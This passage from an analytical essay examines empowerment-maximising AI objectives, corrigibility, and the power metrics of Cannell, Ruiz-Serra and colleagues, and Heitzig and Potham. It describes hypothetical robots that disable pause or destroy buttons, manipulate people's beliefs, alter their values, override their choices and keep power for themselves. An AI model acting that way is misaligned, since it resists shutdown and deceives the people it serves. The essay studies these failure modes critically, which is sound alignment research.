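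Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could create wealth far more efficiently than a brainwashed human could. This is a reason for the AI to give people wealth first, but it can also brainwash them. If the wealth adds 10 bits of empowerment, and making the person reluctant to spend it preserves 3 bits they would otherwise have used up, the AI does both, unless the brainwashing loses more than 3 bits. Cannell also expects that after uploading, expanding human minds could become a better investment than expanding the AI's. The efficiency argument would then give the AI a reason to alter people.

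Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about which values matter. Cannell writes that the values furthest from empowerment are the least robust and the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes answers that these values determine whether the future contains paperclips, featureless pleasure or a varied society of posthumans. He argues that people want fun and freedom from suffering for their own sake, even if evolution gave them those desires because they were useful. Cannell expects competition among posthumans to produce variety, much as selection for reproduction produced the complexity of human life. He may be right, but that isn't a reason to build an AI that adds to the competition. An AI able to empower everyone might instead be able to protect people from it.

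### Whose empowerment, and the same person later

The formula leaves the designer to decide whose actions count. Asked whether the AI would serve all of humanity, animals, aliens, the dead or fictional beings, Cannell answers "maybe yes", depending on how widely the AI recognises agency. He thinks broader conceptions of agency are probably more robust. He also considers treating humanity as one coordinated agent, or treating minds as software patterns that run partly in other people's brains.

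These choices lead to different outcomes. Suppose eight people each control one switch. Considered as a single agent, the group has 8 bits of empowerment, and it would still have 8 bits if one person took over all the switches. An AI that scored humanity as one agent would therefore have no reason to prevent the takeover, whereas an AI that served the other seven people individually would try to prevent it.

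Cannell writes that to compute someone's empowerment over time, the AI must also locate that person in each state it predicts. He infers that an empowering AI would preserve identity, since otherwise there would be nobody to empower. Steiner answers that the AI would treat identity as a constraint on its search, looking for the most powerful thing that still counts as the person by whatever standard the AI uses.

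Suppose the AI can bring about four futures for someone, with the scores below:

| Future | Score in bits | Same body | Same memories | Same values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on as before | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upload with the old values | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upload that wants only power | 25 | No | Yes | No |
| New program with the person's name | 40 | No | No | No |

The outcome depends on the test of identity, because the scores are the same in every case. If the test is the body, the person lives on as before. If it is memory, the AI makes the upload that wants only power. If it is both memory and values, the AI makes the upload with the old values. If a name is enough, the AI makes the new program.

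Gradual change makes such a test harder to write. Suppose the AI may alter 1 per cent of a person's remaining original values each year, and compares the person only with who they were the year before. After 100 years, 37 per cent of the original values remain, and after 500 years, less than 1 per cent. If the AI instead compares the person with their original self and requires a 90 per cent match, it has to stop after ten years. That rule would also have prevented the changes in values that most people go through as they grow up.

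A usable test must allow the changes that people welcome and exclude the others. To write it, a designer needs to know a good deal about what people value, which step 5 was supposed to make unnecessary. Cannell acknowledges that recognising someone's future self is a real problem, but says that every implementation has to deal with it, whatever its utility function. That is a fair point when comparing proposals, but it also means that the hard part of specifying human values remains.

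### Agency for every creature

*Optimizing for Agency?* (2024) develops a similar idea without a formula. In its proposal, every intelligent being, including animals, has a domain of agency that extends until it meets another's. A hungry person asks for a burrito, and a drone delivers it. Someone who wants a house in a field gets construction robots. If another person wants the field to stay empty, the AI instead arranges a negotiation and may not manipulate either side.

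The essay describes further end states. Conscious creatures, even fish, would be practically immortal, because death ends agency. Everyone might live in a simulation, which would give the AI precise control over each person's surroundings, though the essay expresses the hope that people could leave. The AI might intervene against addiction. It might also prevent people from dying or sleeping, since both reduce agency. The essay proposes letting people give up agency if they wish, but this adds a rule about consent that does not follow from maximising agency.

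A reply to the essay points out that nobody has a reliable way to identify the agents in a piece of matter. An AI might therefore create imitations or pictures of agency instead of serving the intended beings. *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* proposes that the AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe and give more options to as many beings as possible. This also requires deciding what counts as a being, and nobody would choose many of the states that would add diversity.

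### Empowering people and obeying them

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. Cannell writes that corrigibility is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong utility function, so an AI whose correct objective was human empowerment would not need it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) takes almost the opposite view and proposes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it.

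Both proposals use the word "empower", but one refers to a principal's power over the AI and the other to a person's power over the world. Max Harms illustrates the first with stories about a corrigible agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. The table compares Cora's behaviour with what an AI would have reason to do if it maximised Prince's empowerment.

| Situation | AI that maximises Prince's empowerment | Cora |
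|---|---|---|
| Prince gets drunk every Friday | Ends the habit, with or without his consent | Offers a remedy and accepts his refusal |
| Prince orders the AI into a coma that may be permanent | Refuses if its future help would add more to his options | Shuts down without protest |
| People are dying far away | Helps only if this increases Prince's options | Raises the matter with Prince and waits |

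The drinking example shows the difference between the two objectives most clearly. A drug that removed Prince's desire for alcohol would leave him healthier and better able to correct Cora, and she expects he would be glad of it afterwards. She still won't give it to him secretly, because doing so might shift power from him to her. An AI that maximised a channel capacity would not have that reason to hold back, since the formula measures how much influence Prince has, regardless of how he got it.

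Obedience also removes Steiner's problem. If Prince wants to spend his fortune, a corrigible agent may warn him about the consequences, but it has no objective that conflicts with the spending. It can help him either commit to a decision or keep his options open.

The question of whose power counts remains, and may become more pressing. A corrigible agent serves whoever its designers name as principal, and Harms's stories present obedience, but not kindness, as a consequence of corrigibility. The agent protects other people only as far as the principal wishes, or as far as harming them would make it harder to correct. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms accepts that such agents would be "amoral". He calls his own research agenda "extremely dangerous" and argues that slowing AI capabilities work would be much wiser, if possible.

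## The toggle board: much influence, no attainable goal

Cannell's proposal and the assistants before it rest on the assumption that people can get what they want more easily when they have more influence over the world. In a preprint dated November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this assumption can be false. In their main example, the robot that gives a person the most empowerment also makes all of that person's goals unattainable.

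### Three quantities

A person and a robot act together for T steps. The person pursues one goal, G, from a list of N goals (the goal family), and the robot never learns which one. The sequence of states that results is the trajectory, ξ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare three quantities:

- Empowerment, E(s), is the closed-loop version, the largest possible directed information I(A → ξ | s) from the person's actions to the trajectory.
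- Goal revelation, I(G; ξ | s), is the number of bits that an observer of the trajectory would learn about the person's goal. If the N goals are equally likely, it cannot exceed log₂ N.
- The attainment probability of a goal is the chance that the person would reach it if they pursued it.

Of empowerment, goal revelation and attainment, only attainment depends on whether the person gets what they want. The formula for empowerment contains no goals, and goal revelation depends on how goals affect behaviour.

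For the lamp that matches its switch setting nine times in ten, all three measures agree if the person is equally likely to want it on or off. Each goal has an attainment probability of 0.9. An observer who sees the lamp learns 0.53 bits about what the person wanted, and the person's empowerment is also 0.53 bits.

### Why the inequalities hold

The main theorem puts the quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

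The third term is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour sends, averaged over the goals they might have.

The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals, and that an observer guesses the person's goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfied. If the average attainment probability is c, the observer is wrong at most a fraction e = 1 − c of the time. Someone who is rarely wrong cannot be very uncertain. Their remaining uncertainty is at most h(e), for whether the guess is wrong, plus e log₂(N − 1), for which of the other goals was the right one. Subtracting both from log₂ N gives

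floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

If c is no better than a random guess, the floor is zero. With four goals, it is 1.37 bits when c is 0.9 and 2 bits when c is 1.

This is the simplest case. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds a power score from the attainment probabilities, and in general the floor rises with that score. The score can be larger than empowerment, so the theorem must use the floor instead. In the score's simplest form, for example, the lamp's owner gets log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, but has only 0.53 bits of empowerment.

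The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. Neither the robot nor the physics responds to the goal directly, so the trajectory cannot reveal more about it than the actions pass on. The exact relationship is

I(A → ξ | s) = I(G; ξ | s) + I(A → ξ | G, s)

The last term is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration, and it is never negative.

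Ordinary mutual information would not support this step, because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp is randomly on or off, and a person nods if its state matches their wish. The lamp alone reveals nothing about the wish, but the lamp and the nod together reveal it completely. The usual proof assumes that once the actions are known, the trajectory gives no further information about the goal. That assumption fails in this example, but Massey's directed information does not require it.

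The third inequality holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

High attainment therefore guarantees high revelation and high empowerment. The two counterexamples show that neither guarantee works in reverse.

### Seven switches and four rooms

A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to be in one of them. A board beside the doors has seven switches that aren't connected to anything. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. The robot must either block the doors and let the person flip the switches, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

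If the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip any of the seven switches or leave the board alone. The trajectory includes the board's state after every step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories. If the doors are open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and then has to stay there, or can remain in the hall throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories.

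| Robot's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment probability of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors blocked | 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors open, switches frozen | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment blocks the doors. The person keeps trying the door they want, but nothing happens, so the trajectory is the same whatever their goal. They could signal their goal with the switches, for example by flipping the third switch to ask for the third room. That would raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits, but the door would stay shut.

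With m switches, N rooms and T steps, the board scores T log₂(m + 1) and the doors score log₂(NT + 1). Each extra step adds the same number of bits to the board's score but fewer and fewer to the doors' score. With seven switches and four rooms, the board scores 30 bits and the doors 5.36 over ten steps, and 300 and 8.65 over a hundred. More switches also widen the gap. With 1,000 switches, four rooms and three steps, the board scores 29.9 bits, while the doors still score 3.70. The board scores higher for any number of steps if there are at least N + 1 switches, though two are enough with three steps and four rooms.

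The result also holds if only the final state counts, rather than the whole trajectory. In three steps, the person can produce 64 arrangements of the switches but only five final positions, so the scores are 6 bits and 2.32 bits. Under this measure, the gap stops growing with the horizon, because seven switches have only 128 arrangements, but it still grows with the number of switches.

The example applies only when time, money or some physical constraint forces an assistant to provide one kind of influence at the expense of another. If the robot could both open the doors and make the switches work in every room, there would be 1,280 trajectories, or 10.3 bits, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would do both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that useless influence will usually be more plentiful than useful influence because human goals are coarse. People care whether a room is clean,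 not where each particle of dust lies. This is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

### The wrong drink every time

The second counterexample is a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. Nine times in ten it delivers what the person asked for, and otherwise it breaks down in the same way whichever button they pressed. An observer can tell from the drink what the person wanted, but learns nothing from a breakdown. If the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

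Now someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. An observer who knows how the machine behaves still learns 0.9 bits, because coffee now means the person wanted tea. But the probability of attaining each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. If the two buttons are the person's only actions, empowerment is 0.9 bits before and after the swap.

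The same thing happens with more goals if the rewiring gives every goal the outcome of a different one and the original machine never satisfied a goal that the person wasn't pursuing. Goal revelation alone therefore can't guarantee anything about whether the person attains their goal. The same symmetry was harmless when an agent labelled its own skills.

The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the button marked "tea". Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get tea nine times in ten. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, rely on such adaptation to train interfaces without knowing what the user wants. They illustrate the problem with a scrambled keyboard. Each key still types exactly one character, so keypresses carry as much information about the characters typed as on an ordinary keyboard, although typing is much harder.

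Their remedy is to assume that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. If X is the user's command, S the current state and S′ the next, they add a second term to the influence of the command:

I(X; S′ | S) + I(S; X) = I(X; (S, S′))

The added term is large when the user gives varied commands overall but a predictable command in each situation.

In one test, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor towards targets while the interface rotated their movements by a hidden angle. An algorithm tried different angles and looked for a high score, without knowing where the targets were. In under 30 minutes, it found interfaces that worked much better than random rotations. For most users, it settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which reverses every direction. One participant said they handled a half turn by doing the opposite of what came naturally, and found a quarter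 turn the hardest.

The added term thus removed confusing interfaces but not reversed ones. The reversed interfaces did little harm, because people could see the cursor going the wrong way and correct it within seconds. Adapting would be much harder if the result took years to appear, or if people could choose only once.

The method also needs a suitable delay between command and result. In recordings of assisted play in *Lunar Lander*, the score had a strong negative correlation with success when Reddy and colleagues set the delay to one step, because the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many commands. The correlation became positive when they set the delay to 1,000 steps, the length of the longest games. They acknowledge that choosing the delay requires knowing the period over which the user wants control.

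Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a measure of attainment detects the swapped wires without any assumption about noisy users. But it requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. If the model includes people who learn to press the other button, a robot that maximises attainment may leave the wires swapped.

### How often the measures agree by chance

The counterexamples show that the measures can diverge, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, the person took one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes. The researchers drew each action's probabilities uniformly at random from all distributions over the five outcomes. Each outcome was also a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

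The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must if the proof and the code are correct. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Most of the uncertainty about the goal came from noise in the outcomes. In a third of the states, two goals also had the same best action, so no observer could tell them apart.

Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. The researchers compare this agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. For an assistant that maximises empowerment, the goal-revelation percentile of the state with the most empowerment would matter more,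 but the preprint does not report it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favours agreement between empowerment and goal revelation. The person might want any of the outcomes, so there are no useless switches, and each goal is matched to its own outcome, so there are no crossed wires. The rank correlation between the two measures still fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The measures therefore differ even in favourable conditions, but the simulations can't show how often an assistant in a real home would face a choice like the one between the switches and the doors.

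### Counting only the outcomes that matter

A defender of empowerment could leave the switches out of the output and count only the person's location. The board then scores 0 bits and the doors score 3.70, so the robot opens the doors. But the designer must know that the switches don't matter, and empowerment was attractive because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary. The robot would also have no reason to keep a switch working if that switch called an ambulance.

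To measure attainment directly, the designer must also decide what matters. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goal family can distort their score, because some goals have many more variations than others. A designer who replaces "be in the first room" with "be in the left half of the first room" and "be in the right half of the first room" gives that room twice the weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how a robot could exploit the choice of goal family.

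To avoid a separate list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as a goal. This makes the switches valuable again. Within three steps, the person can reach 64 states with the switches working and five with the doors open, counting the state they start in. So a robot that counted every state as a goal would block the doors, just as the empowerment maximiser did.

### Counting only the influence people use

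Another reply is that nobody would spend three steps flipping useless switches, so an assistant should measure the influence that people actually exert. The effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures this influence. A person who only tries the doors sends no information when the doors are blocked and 2 bits when they are open, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would open them.

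The figure of 2 bits depends on the person being equally likely to want each of the four rooms. Someone who always wants the third room always takes the same action, and so sends 0 bits whether or not the doors are open. The measure therefore works only if the designer observes or assumes a spread of goals. The theorem that links effective empowerment to reward assumes a spread that favours no state. Five locations and 128 switch patterns make 640 states, so under that assumption people care about the switches as much as the rooms. Because the theorem assumes that no influence is useless, it cannot show that an assistant will ignore useless influence.

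People's behaviour can also change in response to the assistant. Someone who gives up on the blocked doors and starts playing with the switches can send up to 3 bits per step, which makes the board look valuable. Swapping the wires in the drinks machine also leaves the measure unchanged, because the person's button still determines the drink as reliably as before.

People also use their influence to reduce their later options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's influence might hinder them from having the child, which its designers would not want.

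### What the proofs assume

The theorem covers one person with one goal, in a finite world that everyone can observe fully. It also covers only what happens within the T steps, so it does not apply to a goal such as never losing one's savings.

The floor requires goals that never overlap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can achieve this by counting only the first target that the person reaches, but someone who stops at a café on the way to the library then counts as having failed to reach the library. For overlapping goals, they prove a different bound:

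I(G; ξ | s) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the share of interactions in which the person gets what they were pursuing, and q is the average share of the listed goals that a trajectory satisfies. Suppose the list has ten goals, people reach the one they want 80 per cent of the time, and a trajectory satisfies two of them on average. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2, and goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits.

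An operator could estimate both numbers from a deployed system's logs if the logs record what each person wanted and which goals were met. The researchers suggest using the bound to monitor whether users are losing power, but not as a training target. The bound can be positive even when the system is doing harm. For example, if trajectories still satisfy two of the ten goals but never the one the person wants, the bound is 0.32 bits, so an operator would also need to monitor p.

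The preprint includes an unusually detailed statement on the use of AI. One of the researchers developed the questions, framing and candidate results in a long exchange with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude then wrote a first draft, including the derivations, code and tables, under the researcher's direction, and the researcher revised the prose. New instances of Claude, along with Google's Gemini, checked the mathematics and citations for errors. The human authors take full responsibility for the result.

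Readers should therefore check the argument themselves, and much of this is easy. Anyone can count the 512 and 13 trajectories by hand, and checking the swapped drinks machine takes a few lines of arithmetic. The chain of inequalities combines two established results, from Fano and Massey, with the definition of a maximum. The simulation figures are harder to verify without a computer, but the researchers have published their code and random seed.

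## Power as attainable goals, shared among many people

An attainment probability describes one person and one goal, so an AI that serves a population needs a rule for combining many of them. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham presented a first version of such a rule in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and tried it in a small simulation. In August 2026, they derived most of the formulas from axioms.

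The robot has a list of goals that people might hold (the goal family), a model of how a person would act on each goal, and a model of the world. From these it calculates each person's power, without ever learning or guessing what that person actually wants. It then combines the results into one number for the whole population and its future, and favours actions that raise that number.

### One person's power

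A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. C(s,g), the person's capability of attaining g from state s, is 1 if s already satisfies g and 0 if the world has ended without it. Otherwise

C(s,g) = γ_h × average of C(s′,g) over the possible next states s′

The average assumes that the person pursues g, and the discount factor γ_h makes distant goals count for less. If γ_h is 0.9, a goal that the person will certainly reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73. Individual power adds up the capabilities, each raised to a power ζ:

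I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, summing over the goals

Without discounting and with ζ = 2, a person with two certain goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while a person with four goals, each with a probability of 0.5, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit, so setting ζ above 1 expresses a preference for reliability.

The axioms for C require, for example, that it depend only on the probabilities of trajectories. Together, the axioms fix the general form of C, an average over next states, but leave two increasing functions open. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest functions and call this a pragmatic choice.

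Under the axioms for individual power, the names of the goals don't matter, unreachable goals add nothing, and comparisons between two states ignore any goal whose capability is the same in both. Power must therefore depend on a sum over goals. The axioms also require a preference for reliability and indifference to a delay that affects all goals equally, so each goal's capability C must enter the sum as C^ζ, with ζ above 1. Power is the logarithm of this sum because a person's powers in two unrelated situations must add up.

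The axioms do not fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes two cases symmetric. A person who can secure any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and a person who gets one of the k outcomes at random, whatever they do, has −log₂ k bits.

Because of this preference for reliability, a robot can increase a person's power without giving them any choice. Suppose a machine serves tea or coffee on a coin toss and the person has no say. Their power is −1 bit. If the robot rewires the machine to serve only tea, their power rises to 0, although they still have no say and can no longer get coffee. The robot would prefer to install a button for each drink, because that raises their power to 1 bit. But where it cannot offer a choice, it has a reason to make the world predictable.

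Heitzig and Potham also require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so a person always has a goal already attained and their power cannot be negative. The small examples above leave out this already attained goal, as the researchers do in some of their own calculations.

### Many people, moments and possible futures

The second layer combines everyone's power at one moment:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summing over people

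The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot's objective penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, the aggregate is 0 if two people have 1 bit each, and about −0.32 if one has 2 bits and the other has 0. If the first person has 10 bits instead of 2, the aggregate is −0.001. No increase in that person's bits can lift it above 0, so one person's gain never justifies taking another's last bit.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for k other people, each starting with 1 bit, cannot make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this guarantee holds only against gains for one other person. If two others each rise above 2 bits, the robot scores higher by taking the third person's only bit. Protecting one person against gains for the other eight billion or so people alive would require a ξ of about 33. A person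 with 0.1 bits less than their neighbours would then get about ten times as much weight as each of them.

The same parameter, ξ, determines whether an assistant blocks a hallway and traps a bystander. Suppose the user and the bystander each have 1 bit of power, and blocking the hallway gives the user another bit but takes half a bit from the bystander. When ξ is 1, blocking it raises the aggregate from 0 to 0.06, so the assistant does so. When ξ is 2, blocking it lowers the aggregate from 1 to 0.83, so the assistant leaves the hallway open.

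The last two layers cover time and uncertainty. L is the long-term score of a state at time t:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) × 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ], summing over times u from t onwards

E is an average over possible futures, and γ_r is the robot's own discount factor. The parameter η makes the robot prefer steady power to fluctuating power, and ρ makes it prefer certainty to gambles. For one person, with η at 1 and γ_r at 0.9, two moments at 1 bit of power score 0.07, while a moment at 2 bits followed by one at 0 scores −0.20. If ρ is 1, the robot can calculate L one step at a time, which makes learning practical.

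| Layer | What the axioms force | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attaining one goal | An average over next states | Two functions, γ_h, the model of human behaviour |
| One person's power | The logarithm of a sum of C^ζ | ζ, the list of goals |
| Everyone at one moment | The formula for P | ξ, who counts |
| All moments | One of three shapes | The shape, η, γ_r |
| All possible futures | One of three shapes | The shape, ρ |

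The axioms allow the robot's objective to penalise, reward or ignore variation, both over time and across uncertain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise it in both cases because they want the robot to avoid variation.

The order of the layers also matters. The robot combines people first and moments second, so the score doesn't depend on whether the same person is always worst off. If one of two people has 2 bits and the other 0, the score is the same whether they swap places every year or never. The researchers describe the reverse order in an appendix, and it would score taking turns higher when ξ is 2 and η and ρ are 1. They kept the first order for practical reasons, one being that it gives a figure for humanity's power at the present moment.

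#### Choosing actions softly

The robot chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the long-term score it expects after taking that action. If β_r is 5 and it has two actions whose Q values differ by 1, it picks the worse one about once in 33 times.

According to a notice of Heitzig's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2025), an agent that fully maximised the score would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only according to its world model and this definition of power. Soft maximisation is meant to limit the damage if either is wrong.

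The robot can become more likely to harm someone as the population grows. Suppose ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and each person will keep 1 bit of power unless the robot takes it. The robot can either leave everyone alone or permanently take one person's bit. It takes the bit 3 per cent of the time when there is one person, 12 per cent when there are two, and 49.9 per cent when there are a thousand. One person's loss hardly changes the logarithm of a sum over a thousand people, so the robot is almost indifferent between the two actions. To keep the rate at 3 per cent with a thousand people, it would need a β_r of about 3,500. These figures are calculated from the formulas, and Heitzig and Potham do not discuss the effect.

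### Menus, confirmations and promises

When a robot gives a person another option, channel capacity never falls, however many options the person already has, but individual power can fall, because the robot's model allows for the person making mistakes. Several results that Heitzig and Potham prove about simple situations depend on this.

In the first, the robot decides how many options to offer. Each option satisfies a different goal, and the person picks the right one e^β times as often as any particular wrong one, where β measures their rationality. The best number of options is about

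k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

When β is 3 and ζ is 2, the robot offers about 19 options, which gives the person 2.40 bits of power. Two options would give 0.86 bits, and a hundred would give 1.51.

With nineteen options, this person picks the right one only 53 per cent of the time. With ζ still at 2, a more rational person would get a longer menu and would still be right only slightly more than half the time. The researchers prefer ζ = 2 for reasons of symmetry, but a designer who wants fewer mistakes needs a larger value. With ζ at 10, the robot offers the original person two options, and that person is right 95 per cent of the time.

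#### Asking again

The second result concerns orders given by mistake. A person wants the robot to do A or B, and each of their answers is wrong with probability ε. The robot commits itself to act once it has received k matching answers in a row, and it starts again if they don't match. For either goal, the person's capability is

C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k q)

where q is the probability that the answers don't match. With γ_h at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, C is 0.891 for one answer, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham found that it would ask twice with the same numbers, because their formula did not discount the first round of questions.

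Under the 2026 formula, the robot asks for more confirmations when the error rate ε is moderate than when it is very low or close to 50 per cent. It asks for none at 1 per cent, two at 30 per cent, and none at 49 per cent, where a confirmation is little more informative than a coin toss.

This calculation assumes a robot that values only the person's current power. A robot that also values later power would ask more often, because asking delays an irreversible act and so preserves the person's choice. The researchers expect the robot to obey eventually, since a goal adds nothing to the person's power if the robot would never let them attain it.

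The advance commitment matters a great deal here because without it, a robot given an order would compare a person who still has a choice with one who has used it up. The same comparison kept the token unspent in the earlier example.

#### Binding itself

The objective also gives the robot a reason to make commitments. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person's power is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't explain them, the person presses one at random and attains whichever goal they have half the time, which gives −1 bit. If it commits to doing A for the first button and B for the second, a rational person has 1 bit.

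Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for one fully rational person and a robot that always takes its best action. The robot can do no better than commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. A real robot could not explain its whole policy. If it has only a few buttons to label, Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping similar goals and giving each group a button.

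In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham state that they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not to be realistic. The model of human behaviour is therefore used both to predict what people will do and to give the robot good incentives, and a change that helps with one can harm the other.

### Pause and destroy buttons

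In the last formal example, a person has buttons to pause or destroy a robot, and the robot controls whether each button works. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it is not. Each working button adds one bit, because the person can also choose whether to press it. The robot expects the person to want it paused with probability p at each step, and to destroy it with probability q whenever they can.

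According to the proposition, the robot disables the destroy button for most values, because destruction permanently ends its help. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help is too large.

The proof does not quite fit the objective. It raises the number of bits to a power, y^(−ξη), where the objective raises 2 to a multiple of that number. The 2025 version measured power in this example by the number of options, for which the first expression is correct, and the later proof kept the expression but changed the unit. With the objective's own formula, ξη = 1 and d = y − x, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

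γ_r p (2^d − 1) < 1

The table gives the largest p at which it does so when γ_r is 0.99.

| Bits that the robot's help adds | Largest p, by the proof's approximation | Largest p, by the objective's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

The qualitative result still holds, but the robot's tolerance for being paused shrinks much faster as it becomes more useful. A robot that doubles a person's options always accepts a pause button, while one that multiplies them by a thousand accepts it only if it expects the person to use it on fewer than about one step in a thousand. The researchers list corrigibility among the likely consequences of their objective. For pausing, this holds best when the assistant is weak, and a robot is more likely to disable the button the more likely people are to press it.

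The robot is much less likely to enable the destroy button. If its help adds 3 bits and p is 1 per cent, it enables both buttons only when q is below about 1 in 2,800 per step.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that people's dependence on the robot could be reduced by including in the world model a small chance, at every step, that the robot stops working or starts to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. They have not worked out how this would affect the buttons.

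### Behaviour that the researchers expect but have not proved

The 2026 paper lists further kinds of behaviour as hypotheses, and the 2025 version works through small examples of several. Under these hypotheses, the robot would follow useful social norms, such as driving on the side of the road that others use. It would also divide resources equally if each extra unit adds the same number of bits of power as the one before, or fewer. If power grows fast enough with resources, the robot gives everything to one person, as happens when one unit of a resource is available and a share m gives m² bits.

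The robot would also withhold dangerous things. In one example from the 2025 version, a person has 100 options while awake, and the robot can give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds to their power because they might want to take it. With a robot discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below roughly one in a million per step. The robot would therefore withhold the pill from a person with a considered wish to use it if it expected them to act on that wish.

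#### Useful false beliefs

Another example involves deception. Two people each choose whether to yield or stand firm, and the table gives the probability that each attains their goal.

| First person | Second person | First attains goal | Second attains goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Yields | Stands firm | 1/3 | 1 |
| Stands firm | Yields | 1 | 1/3 |
| Stands firm | Stands firm | 1/6 | 1/6 |

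Each person does best by yielding if they expect the other to stand firm, and by standing firm if they expect the other to yield. If both have correct expectations, one yields and the other stands firm. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the aggregate is then −3.32 bits. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will stand firm, both yield, and the aggregate rises to −1.83 bits.

Heitzig and Potham write that the better outcome "might justify" the manipulation. They also suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect of one another and what the robot predicts they will do. The unmodified objective has no term for honesty, so the robot keeps people's beliefs accurate only where accuracy helps them attain goals.

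#### Power that the robot keeps

The robot may also become more powerful than the people it serves. For example, it might open a series of boxes, each containing ten switches, only four of which have labels that people can read. It hands over those four and moves on to the next box, because explaining or transferring the other six would take time. After a hundred boxes, people control 400 switches and the robot controls 600. The robot also flips its own switches whenever it has to do so to open the next box.

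Heitzig and Potham describe their aim as managing the balance of power between humans and AI, but their formula contains only human power. It does not directly penalize a growing gap as long as people's own power also grows. The researchers call it debatable whether such a gap is a problem. The gap would matter if the robot's model were wrong or someone else took control of the robot, but neither possibility affects the score unless the designer adds it to the world model.

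#### The simulation

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a grid world with one person, one robot and a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal. The program first learned how the person would move towards each goal, and the robot then learned its own policy with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way.

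The experiment shows that a program can learn this objective in a small world. It does not show that the objective works better than channel capacity, because an assistant that maximised human empowerment would also have a reason to open the door. The experiment had only one person, so it could not test how the robot divides power, and it included no buttons, commitments or chances to deceive. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to later work.

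### Who counts

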